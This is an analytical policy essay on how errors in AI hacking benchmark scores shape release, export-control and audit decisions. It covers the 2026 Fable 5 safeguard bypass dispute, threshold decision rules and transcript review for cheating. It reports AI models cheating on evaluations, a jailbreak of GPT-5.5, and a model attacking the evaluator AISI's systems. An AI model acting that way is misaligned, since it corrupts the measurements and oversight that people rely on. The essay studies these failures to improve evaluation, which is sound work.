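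| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Reason given by the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | Foreign military intelligence might use the models |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for listed organisations | Appropriate safeguards for certain trusted partners |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn | New evaluation of "diversion risks" |

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter named China and Russia among the countries of concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the order does not match its stated reason, the risk of diversion (a product reaching users who are not supposed to have it). Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but he restricted all foreign nationals and did not explain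 what military-intelligence users would do with the models. The essay also doubts that the law treats using a model over the internet as an export, since the user never receives the model itself.

The government issued the order because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business reported that a senior official said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. It also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

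Anthropic's account of the evidence is very different. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, the company said that the letter contained no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor flaws that were already known. After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

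Comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right approach, because a way around its safeguards adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a task easy enough for every model can't show what Fable 5 would have done on a harder one with its safeguards bypassed. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities, while according to the account given to Fox Business, it exposed all of them. The public evidence doesn't include a test that would settle this disagreement.

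The two sides also had no common scale for judging how serious the bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria:

- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. On the officials' account, it would score high on both.

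### What changed before the government lifted the controls

The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it. Lutnick also cited "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

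By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

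It is not clear which of these persuaded the government, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted at the time. If CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the new classifier can hardly be the whole explanation, and the promises or the repaired relationship may have mattered as much. In July, the head of Commerce's export control bureau told a House committee that the original order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Neither side's public explanation of the withdrawal includes a new measurement of the model's hacking ability.

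Officials were reacting to a reported bypass and to how they thought Anthropic had handled it, so a hacking score a third higher or lower would probably not have prevented the order or changed the date of its withdrawal by much. Taking a third off the model's CyScenarioBench score would have left it at about 24%, still well above the 16.6% scored by Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request.

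Only a much larger error in measuring the new model's hacking ability could have mattered. If the model had been no better at hacking than Opus 4.8, getting past its safeguards would have given an attacker nothing new, and the government would have had little reason to act. Its CyScenarioBench score would have had to fall by more than half to match Opus 4.8's.

### How one error can hide another

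These decisions used three separate inputs: a measurement of what the model can do, evidence about how well its safeguards work, and a judgement about the people who will use it. A crude formula shows how they combine:

$$R = C \times f \times u$$

$R$ is the expected harm, $C$ is the harm one attacker could do with the unprotected model, $f$ is the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent, and $u$ is the number of attackers who get access. Real risks do not multiply this neatly. A skilled attacker, for instance, can do more harm and is also better at getting past safeguards.

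The formula helps explain why an error of a third in the capability score changed so little. In April, Anthropic was choosing whether to release to a few dozen vetted organisations or to the general public. That choice could change $u$ enormously, while the error would only multiply $C$ by two-thirds or four-thirds.

Errors in $C$ and $f$ can cancel out. Suppose a developer overestimates the capability score $C$ by a third and underestimates $f$ by a quarter. The estimate of $R$ is still exactly right, since 4/3 × 3/4 = 1. If someone then corrects only $C$, the estimate of $R$ becomes 25% too low, and the developer may loosen access when it should be repairing the safeguards.

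Trust in users can hide weak safeguards in the same way. While only vetted partners had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic could use its classifiers to monitor use without blocking it. A lack of incidents in that period would have been little evidence that blocking would work against the public. With GPT-5.5, an inaccurate score for an unfinished version of Mythos Preview made Anthropic's caution seem less justified than it was.

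Mistakes behind the June order are hard to trace because it combined several inputs. Lutnick gave a reason about users, the government acted after a report about safeguards, and how dangerous either problem was depended on the model's ability. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, the government took two models away from their users because of a misjudgement, and the new classifier makes the order look more justified than it was. If it was as serious as officials said, thousands of hours of pre-launch testing, some of it by the US government and AISI, missed a major weakness.

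## When a score error changes a decision, and what it costs

An error in a hacking score matters only if it moves the model across a threshold or changes the measures someone takes, such as who gets access or how tightly the developer guards the weights. An error of a third would probably not have changed Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but a much smaller one can change a decision about a model close to a threshold.

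Not every developer sets a threshold for hacking ability. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that Anthropic's safety policy used to describe dangerous hacking abilities without setting an exact threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category. A wrong score can therefore affect Anthropic's decisions only by influencing its leaders' judgement.

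### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hacking test has 100 tasks, and a developer restricts any model that can solve at least 42 of them. One model passes 46, but reviewers find that it cheated on 12 of those. It could have solved six of the 12 without cheating, and a larger token budget would have let it solve eight of the tasks it failed.

| How the tester counts | Score | Threshold of 42 | Threshold of 50 |
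|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passes | 46 | Restrict | Release |
| Clean passes only | 34 | Release | Release |
| Corrected for cheating | 40 | Release | Release |
| Corrected for token budget | 54 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Corrected for both | 48 | Restrict | Release |

The model's real score is 48, so at a threshold of 42 the developer should restrict it. The raw score of 46 leads to the right decision by luck, because cheating added six points and the small budget took away eight. A reviewer who corrects only for the cheating gets 40, which is further from the real score and leads to the wrong decision. At a threshold of 50, correcting only for the budget gives 54 and leads to a needless restriction.

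Real testers don't know in advance how many of the cheated tasks the model could have solved, or how many a larger budget would add. If $h$ and $g$ are those two numbers, the model reaches the lower threshold when

$$34 + h + g \geq 42$$

The tester therefore only has to find out whether $h + g$ is at least eight. If a rerun with more tokens adds eight solves, the model reaches 42 even if it could not have solved any of the cheated tasks, so how the tester counts those tasks doesn't affect the decision. If the rerun adds nothing, the decision depends on whether the model can solve eight of the 12 cheated tasks honestly, and the tester should close the shortcuts and run those tasks again.

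### Combining several tests

Developers usually have several test results, and the rule for combining them determines which errors matter. Doctors have the same problem when they order more than one test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes rules under which a diagnosis requires a positive result from one test, a majority of tests, or all of them.

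Suppose a developer runs five independent hacking tests. Each has a 10% chance of flagging a model that is below the threshold, and an 80% chance of flagging one that is above it. If a flag from any one test triggers restrictions, the chance of wrongly restricting a model below the threshold is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

| Tests needed to trigger restrictions | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a dangerous model |
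|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.03% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

If a high score on any one of the five tests is enough to restrict a model, one inflated score can restrict a harmless model. Requiring high scores on all five means that one deflated score can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer could therefore make its decisions much stricter or more lenient by changing how many tests it requires, even if the scores stayed the same.

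OpenAI used a rule close to the strictest one for GPT-5.2-Codex, one of its coding models. It considered excellent results on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, CVE-Bench and a set of cyber ranges necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. On the ranges, the model completed eight of 11 scenarios, one of them by a route the designers had not intended. Without that pass, it would have completed seven, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. The extra pass did not affect the rating, because OpenAI judged the model too inconsistent for High.

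OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High level, but it applied the High safeguards because it could not rule that out. OpenAI had changed both the model and the amount of proof it required, so the difference between the two models' ratings does not measure a difference in ability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set, but none of the 13 in a newer one from start to finish. Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the "alert threshold", a lower level it uses as an early warning, but not the critical level, and it kept its safeguards for hacking in place. With a graded response like this, an error in either set of challenges does less harm than it would if the only options were full restrictions or none.

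### Tests that fail together

The figures for five tests assume that the tests' errors are independent. That assumption fails when tests share tasks, because a model that has memorised a solution will pass wherever the task appears. It also fails when tests share a harness, because a harness that loses track of a model's earlier work can lower every score at once.

Shared faults can make a set of tests much less reliable than it looks. If five independent tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all five miss it in about one case in 3,000. But if half of each test's misses come from a fault in the shared harness that makes all five tests fail together, all five miss it in about one case in ten, even though each test still misses 20% of the time.

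*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where the second of two positively dependent tests is worse at detecting the cases the first missed. Running a second hacking test in the same harness is therefore a poor check on a surprisingly low score.

How shared faults affect false alarms depends on the rule. If all five tests raise false alarms on the same models, the any-one rule has a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 41%. The rate could exceed 41% if the tests tend to raise false alarms on different models. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the upper limit for two tests as the sum of their separate rates. By the same reasoning, the limit for these five tests is 50%.

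AI benchmarks in general overlap heavily. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 54 benchmarks for AI agents and stopped selecting after 12, because each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already selected. *BenchScope* (2026) estimated that six common language-model benchmarks carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Neither result is specifically about hacking, and two tests can also agree because both are accurate. Still, the results are a good reason not to count five similar scores as five separate pieces of evidence.

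Companies also share hacking tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists Amazon, Anthropic and Meta as users of Cybench. Anthropic has reported results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, OpenAI has also used it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes ten challenges from it. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but a fault in one can affect several companies' ratings.

Google DeepMind has retired its other hacking tests because they added little to its main benchmark. This saves work, but any fault in that benchmark now affects the decision more.

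### How sure to be before restricting a model

A developer never knows for certain that a model is above a threshold, so it needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above it, $a$ the cost of restricting a model needlessly, and $b$ the cost of releasing a dangerous one without protection. Restricting the model has an expected cost of $(1-p)a$, and releasing it has an expected cost of $pb$. Restricting is cheaper when

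$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a missed danger does nine times as much harm as a needless restriction, then $a = 1$, $b = 9$ and the cut-off is 10%. Among ten models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, on average one is dangerous and nine are harmless. Restricting all ten therefore does an average of nine units of harm, one for each harmless model, and releasing them all does the same amount through the one dangerous model.

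Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the cut-off as $1/(1+B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With $B = b$ and $H = a$, this is the same formula. Because $B$ is the net benefit of treatment, $b$ should include only the harm that a restriction would prevent. If attackers could do the same damage with another model, $b$ is small no matter how dangerous the restricted model is.

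In the worked example, the rule effectively lowers the threshold from 42 to about 36, which makes the decision less sensitive to errors. With 100 tasks, a score near the middle has a standard error of about five points, if the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Without other information, a score of 40 means there is about a 34% chance that the model's true rate is above 42. That is well over 10%, so the developer should restrict the model even after correcting for only one of the two errors. A score of 34 means the chance is only about 5%, so counting every cheated pass as a failure still leads to the wrong decision.

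Google DeepMind includes a safety margin of this kind to account for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards.

The rule can also show that a way of combining tests requires too many flags before restricting a model. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being above the threshold, and restricts it only if all five tests in the earlier table flag it. If at least one test does not, the chance that the model is above the threshold is still 14%. With a cut-off of 10%, the developer should restrict it anyway.

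Anterola and colleagues propose one minimum threshold for all companies, with a different standard of proof. A model would trigger extra safeguards if the lower end of the confidence interval for its completion rate on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company, was above zero. This requirement is meant to stop one noisy run from deciding the result. The harness, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens would be fixed in advance.

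However, with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero as soon as one run succeeds. For one success in ten, it is about 0.25%. A single success would therefore still decide the result, and Kimi K3's one completion would have been enough. One cheated run or one setup error could cause a false alarm, but chance alone can't, because a model with no ability to complete the attack never does.

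If the lower end of the uncertainty range had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 20% of the time would get fewer than three in about two-thirds of tests. Checking the transcript of any single success would be better protection than requiring more successes.

The rule fails when the threshold is defined by harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and again in the harm of leaving it untreated. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the probability that a model is above it already reflects how much harm the model would do. A developer can instead check whether the expected harm exceeds the cost of a restriction divided by the fraction of the harm it would prevent. If a restriction costs one unit and prevents half the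 harm, it is worthwhile when the expected harm is above two units.

More testing helps only if it could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two cut-offs for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors should not treat below the lower cut-off, should treat at once above the higher one, and should test further between the two. An AI developer can often restrict a model temporarily while it runs more tests, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026.

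### Whether to tolerate scores that are too high

The best argument for tolerating inflated scores is that a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary restriction and is harder to undo. A developer can lift a mistaken restriction after a better test, but a company can't get stolen customer records back. Rapid progress also limits how long the error matters. AISI estimates that time horizons double every 4.7 months, so a model whose time horizon is overstated by a factor of two is restricted less than five months before a successor would have needed the same restrictions.

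Restricting a model takes a tool away from defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws. It also concentrates access in a few firms, because the developer or the government has to choose whom to trust, and large companies are easier to vet than small ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) want tests to show which stages of an attack AI makes cheaper, so that defenders can set priorities. An inflated result for one stage could draw money away from a stage that needs it more.

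False alarms may also make people less likely to believe later warnings. A sensitive rule does the most damage to trust while dangerous models are rare, because a larger share of its alarms are then false. If any one of five tests can raise the alarm and one in 20 tested models is above the threshold, only about 11% of alarms are real. If half of the models are above it, about 70% are real.

Needless restrictions are also hard to recognise afterwards. If no attacks follow, people can easily conclude that the restriction worked and leave it in place.

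### Whether to tolerate scores that are too low

There are also reasons to tolerate deflated scores. Ability is only one part of risk, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue. A score obtained under the conditions most attackers face may predict their success better than the model's maximum score does. A developer that underestimates a closed model can also tighten its safeguards after release if misuse appears, and defenders can use the model in the meantime.

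This is a better argument for realistic tests than for accepting errors. If a broken harness lowers a score as much as a small budget would, the lower score still doesn't reflect what attackers can spend, and nobody knows how much to add back.

Deflated scores are dangerous mainly because they may go unnoticed until someone does harm with the model. A low score gives the developer a reason to stop testing, and few people have an incentive to challenge it. It can also lead the developer to protect the model's weights poorly or run the model internally with too little supervision, so the harm can begin before release.

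### Evidence on the disputed facts

People who disagree about which error is worse usually also disagree about how much harm attackers would do with the model, whether a release can be reversed, how much defenders lose when access is restricted, or whether false alarms make later warnings less credible.

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the damage from public access to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They add their own assumptions about the number of attacks, their success rates and how much access attackers would get.

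One paper concludes that effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of extra harm a year under public access. The estimate helps show which assumptions matter, but the paper describes its inputs as illustrative, and the estimate is weak evidence of what would happen.

Even the starting figure greatly affects the decision rule. If $b$ is nine times $a$ at $500 billion and changes in proportion to that figure, the cut-off ranges from about 5% at the top of the confidence interval to 36% at the bottom. In the worked example, a developer using the central estimate would restrict the model that scored 40, but one using the lowest estimate would release it.

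Publishing a model's weights is permanent, as UK AISI points out. A developer that keeps the weights can still withdraw the model or block users, though this doesn't undo attacks that have already happened. The export controls on Fable 5 showed that a company can switch a closed model off and on again within weeks. The case for accepting false alarms is therefore much stronger when deciding whether to publish weights than when deciding on a closed release.

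The harm to defenders depends on the type of restriction. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex but still released the model, with monitoring and a trusted-access scheme for advanced functions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. A false alarm with these consequences harms defenders far less than one that keeps a model from everyone outside a few dozen organisations, though neither case provides a measurement of the attacks defenders failed to prevent.

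Attackers may also benefit more than defenders from extra use of a model. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared results at different spending levels on Cybench and on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement in the BOTS run. This is only weak evidence for restricting access, because it comes from one defensive test and doesn't cover finding and fixing software flaws, where defenders have reported large gains.

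The evidence is weakest on whether unconfirmed warnings reduce trust. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and later concluded that it had not. In hacking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. These cases show that a developer can issue early warnings and later report that it did not confirm the danger, but they don't show whether customers or officials took the next warning less seriously.

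On this evidence, a developer should accept a fairly high risk of false alarms when deciding whether to publish the weights of a very capable model. For a closed model with working safeguards, $a$ and $b$ are probably closer together, so the developer should worry as much about an inflated score as a deflated one.

### Errors in the growth rate

Governments and companies also use test scores to estimate how fast AI hacking ability is growing. AISI tracks this growth rate to help governments prepare, and works with organisations such as the NCSC that advise businesses. If the estimated rate is too low, laws and defences can arrive too late, even if every current score is accurate.

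If ability doubles every $d$ months, it takes

$$T = d\,\log_2 F$$

months to grow by a factor of $F$. Suppose a government wants a law in force before models can complete hacking tasks eight times as long as today's, which is three doublings away. At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it has 24 months. At the revised estimate of 4.7 months, it has about 14. A law that takes 18 months to pass and implement would be six months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

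An error in the current level has a more limited effect than an error in the growth rate, which gets worse with every doubling. If testers measure the time horizon at half its true value, their forecast date will be off by one doubling time, however far ahead they are looking. The same percentage error in every model's time horizon doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, but an error that grows over time does. For example, a small token budget holds back newer models more than older ones, so it makes progress look slower than it is.

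The estimate also depends on which years it covers. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. An eightfold increase would take about 29 months at the first rate and 17 at the second. Very short periods can mislead. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' capture-the-flag score rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A straight line through those two points would pass 100% less than two months later, so it can't describe how ability grows after that.

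*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the growth rate of offensive AI determines whether the financial system is above or below each threshold. The model assumes exponential growth and a single attacker, so it can show how much depends on the growth rate, but it can't be used to estimate that rate.

Some investments are worthwhile at any plausible rate of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and ways to track trends as examples. A fixed legal deadline depends much more on an accurate forecast.

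Lawmakers could instead write a law that takes effect when models reach a trigger level of ability, but they would still need the growth rate to allow for preparation time. If a measure takes 18 months to put in place and ability doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger has to be about one-fourteenth of the level that lawmakers are worried about. If ability doubles every eight months, about one-fifth is enough. If officials prepare the measure beforehand and can apply it in two months, the trigger can be about 75% of that level with the 4.7-month doubling time and 84% with the eight-month one, so an error in the growth rate matters much less.

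## What an integrity audit should require

When a model scores close to a threshold, its developer and anyone else who relies on the result need to know whether a few looked-up answers or a small token budget would change the developer's decision. An integrity audit is an independent check that the model got its score in the way claimed and that the test conditions did not lower the score. The EU and three US states have rules on how developers assess dangerous abilities, but none of those rules clearly requires this check.

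### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Developers can choose other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must:

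- run tests that are accurate, apply outside the test environment and give consistent results when repeated
- use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and match what the attackers they are worried about could get from the model
- give testers enough time, computing power and engineering help, including help to find bugs and refusals that lower scores
- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted reference model or a proper search finds nobody suitable
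- leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation

The code is more specific about scores that are too low than about scores that are too high. It covers inflated scores with a general standard that results must be "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". A score that included looked-up answers would fail that standard, but the code mentions reading transcripts only as one example of how a developer might show that its results are accurate. Other examples are larger samples and repeated runs, which would not expose a walkthrough that the model can find on every attempt.

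Signatories also have to send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of input and output from each relevant test. Five is too few to reveal most cheating. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of CAISI's CVE-Bench logs, and at that rate five random transcripts would have only a 22% chance of including one with successful cheating. A reviewer would need 61 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 1,000 at the 0.3% rate on Cybench. The code lets the AI Office ask for more samples but doesn't require enough for a proper check.

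California's SB 53 covers testing in much less detail. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a safety framework. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The section prescribes no test method, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

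The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, the Act requires the same framework and transparency report as California does. It also creates an oversight office that can add reporting rules. The office could use this power to require reporting of token budgets or cheating rates, but the Act does not oblige it to.

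Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Neither ban applies to a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that never read its transcripts could honestly believe an inflated score, and a court would have to decide whether not reading them was reasonable. That defence should become harder to use as more evaluators routinely review transcripts. The shared definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the bans may also not apply to a misleading figure for how much a model helps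 a human hacker, unless the developer's own framework covers that kind of help.

Illinois has gone further than either state. Its law, signed on 6 July, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and cover compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

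These audits may still not examine any test scores. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that they check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can check that a company reviewed transcripts for cheating only if the company committed to doing so in its framework. A company can therefore make its audit easier to pass by promising less.

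### The case for compulsory audits

To justify compulsory integrity audits, supporters have to show that decisions depend on scores, that errors in the scores are large enough to matter, that audits would find the errors, and that the burden of audits would be smaller than the harm from the errors.

Some decisions depend on scores. The NSA uses classified benchmarks to identify covered models, and the EU code requires signatories to define measurable levels of capability. But the best-known decisions of 2026, on Mythos Preview and Fable 5, were not based on a benchmark, so auditing either model's benchmark scores would probably not have changed them. This is a good reason to focus audits on models near a threshold and on the evidence decision-makers use, which for Mythos Preview was mostly a list of discovered flaws and working exploits.

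The errors can be large, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and AISI's results at different token budgets show. The worst inflation may come from public benchmarks and unreviewed runs. AISI, for example, already reads the transcripts behind its published results, so the scores that matter most may already be the least inflated. But reading transcripts doesn't help with deflated scores, because a reviewer can't tell from a run that stopped early how much more the model would have solved.

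Reviewers have found many errors when they looked for them. CAISI searched its old logs and found a misplaced flag, loopholes in a grader, and prompts with missing or overly broad rules. It also discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this from transcripts the other evaluators had published, because the test's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setting.

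Audits can find honest mistakes, but they are much less likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose engine software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Most known errors in hacking scores look like honest mistakes, but this offers limited reassurance because successful deception would not be among the known errors.

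The cost of audits is the hardest part of the case to establish, but a Federation of American Scientists plan for outside assessors to test models for the US government gives a rough idea. Its estimated running costs are $20–50 million a year for 15–30 evaluations, or about $0.7–3.3 million each. New York's law treats $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic. At the higher price, the audits would pay for themselves if one in 300 prevented a loss of that size.

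Fees may matter less than an audit's other drawbacks, though. An audit can delay a model that defenders need, and a passed audit can make people trust a score more than they should. Nobody has measured either effect, or how often an audit would change a decision. There is therefore a convincing argument for auditing a few very capable models close to a threshold, where one wrong decision could do great harm, but only a weak one for auditing every test of every model.

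### The errors each requirement would catch

Some of the requirements below reveal cheating, some reveal scores that are too low, and some let outsiders notice either problem.

| Requirement | Error it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep transcripts and review them for cheating | Looked-up answers, grader faults, runs cut short | Memorised solutions |
| Report raw, clean-only and rerun scores together | Corrections that overshoot | Cheating that nobody detected |
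| Report results at several token budgets | Scores held down by a small budget | Gains beyond the largest budget |
| Prove that the tested version is the released one | Scores from an unfinished model | Later changes to tools or safeguards |
| Test with safeguards on and off | Refusals counted as inability | Jailbreaks that someone finds later |
| Include unpublished tasks | Memorised or published solutions | Faults in tasks that few people have seen |
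| Have an independent team rerun part of the test | Setup mistakes and selective reporting | Faults that both teams share |
| State a margin of error | Differences due to chance | Systematic error |
| Correct published scores | Known errors that stay in use | Errors that nobody looks for |

An audit should require **transcripts** of the test runs. Most of the other checks depend on them, because nobody can reclassify a run without a record of it. Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, so CAISI uses several AI models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), each reviewer gets the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating, the original grade and the intended solution. It reports its findings, the numbers of the relevant messages and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the reviewers' confidence and counts a case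 of cheating if the average is at least 5.

CAISI recommends starting with automated reviewers that mark too many transcripts as suspicious, then removing the false alarms. The reviewers became more reliable when they were given the intended solution, because the flags that models must find turn up in so many places that an honest solution can look suspicious. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* introduces a later joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and validate these tools. The paper includes case studies that use Inspect Scout, a free tool from AISI and Meridian Labs.

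An auditor also has to estimate how much cheating the tool missed. Suppose the tool clears 1,000 passes, and the auditor reads 100 of these at random and finds no cheating. The true rate among the cleared passes could still be as high as 3%, or 30 cheated passes. The audit report should give that upper limit, because "we found no cheating" means very little without it.

Impossible tasks are another useful check, because a model can pass one only by cheating or through a grading fault. CAISI describes a study in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated on them in most cases. An auditor could mix a few such tasks into a hacking test to see whether the review catches any passes. The test environment would have to be very secure, since a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible led a model to attack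 AISI's own systems.

Transcripts can also expose a weak harness. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would get the model to solve more tasks.

The Dreadnode study suggests that a raw pass rate can be too high and a clean solve rate too low. An audit should therefore require both to be reported alongside a third score, from rerunning the affected tasks with the shortcut closed.

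The new prompt used in the rerun can change the task's difficulty as well as the model's honesty. CAISI advises evaluators to state exactly the rules they intend to enforce and to keep hints out of them. The auditor should publish the old and new prompts together so that readers can judge whether the new wording made the task easier.

**Token budgets.** The developer should publish the full curve of scores against token budget, which takes little extra testing because one set of long runs usually produces all of it. The largest budget should match what a serious attacker could afford. This is close to the EU code's rule that elicitation must match the abilities of the relevant attackers.

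**The tested version.** Some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. A developer could prevent this confusion by recording digital fingerprints of the weights it gave to testers and the weights it released. Matching fingerprints would show that the weights are the same, but not that the tools, system prompt or safeguards are. Outsiders who can reach the model only over the internet can't check the fingerprints, so they would have to repeat some hard tasks on the public version.

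Even a correct match goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an audit's findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For a hacking score, a new harness or a much larger token budget would be a sensible trigger. The EU code already lists extra tools and computing power among the changes that can require a developer to update its report.

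The EU code requires signatories to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which in practice means testing with the safeguards on and off. Neither test can prove that the safeguards will hold. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, so an auditor who stopped after five hours might have reported that there was none.

When a test runs on the developer's computers, its unpublished tasks stay private only if the developer doesn't keep the prompts. The EU code forbids signatories to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and American law could copy this rule. A second team should also inspect the tasks, since the public can't.

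An audit should require **an independent rerun** by a second team using its own harness. The team should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a discrepancy. If a model has an even chance on each of 100 tasks, two properly conducted runs with one attempt per task will differ by more than about 14 points one time in 20. With five attempts per task in both runs, that threshold falls to about six points. An auditor who skips this calculation could accuse a developer of inflating a score that was high by chance.

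The margin of error should cover random variation. The report should separately give the range of results from different ways of counting runs in which the model cheated, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

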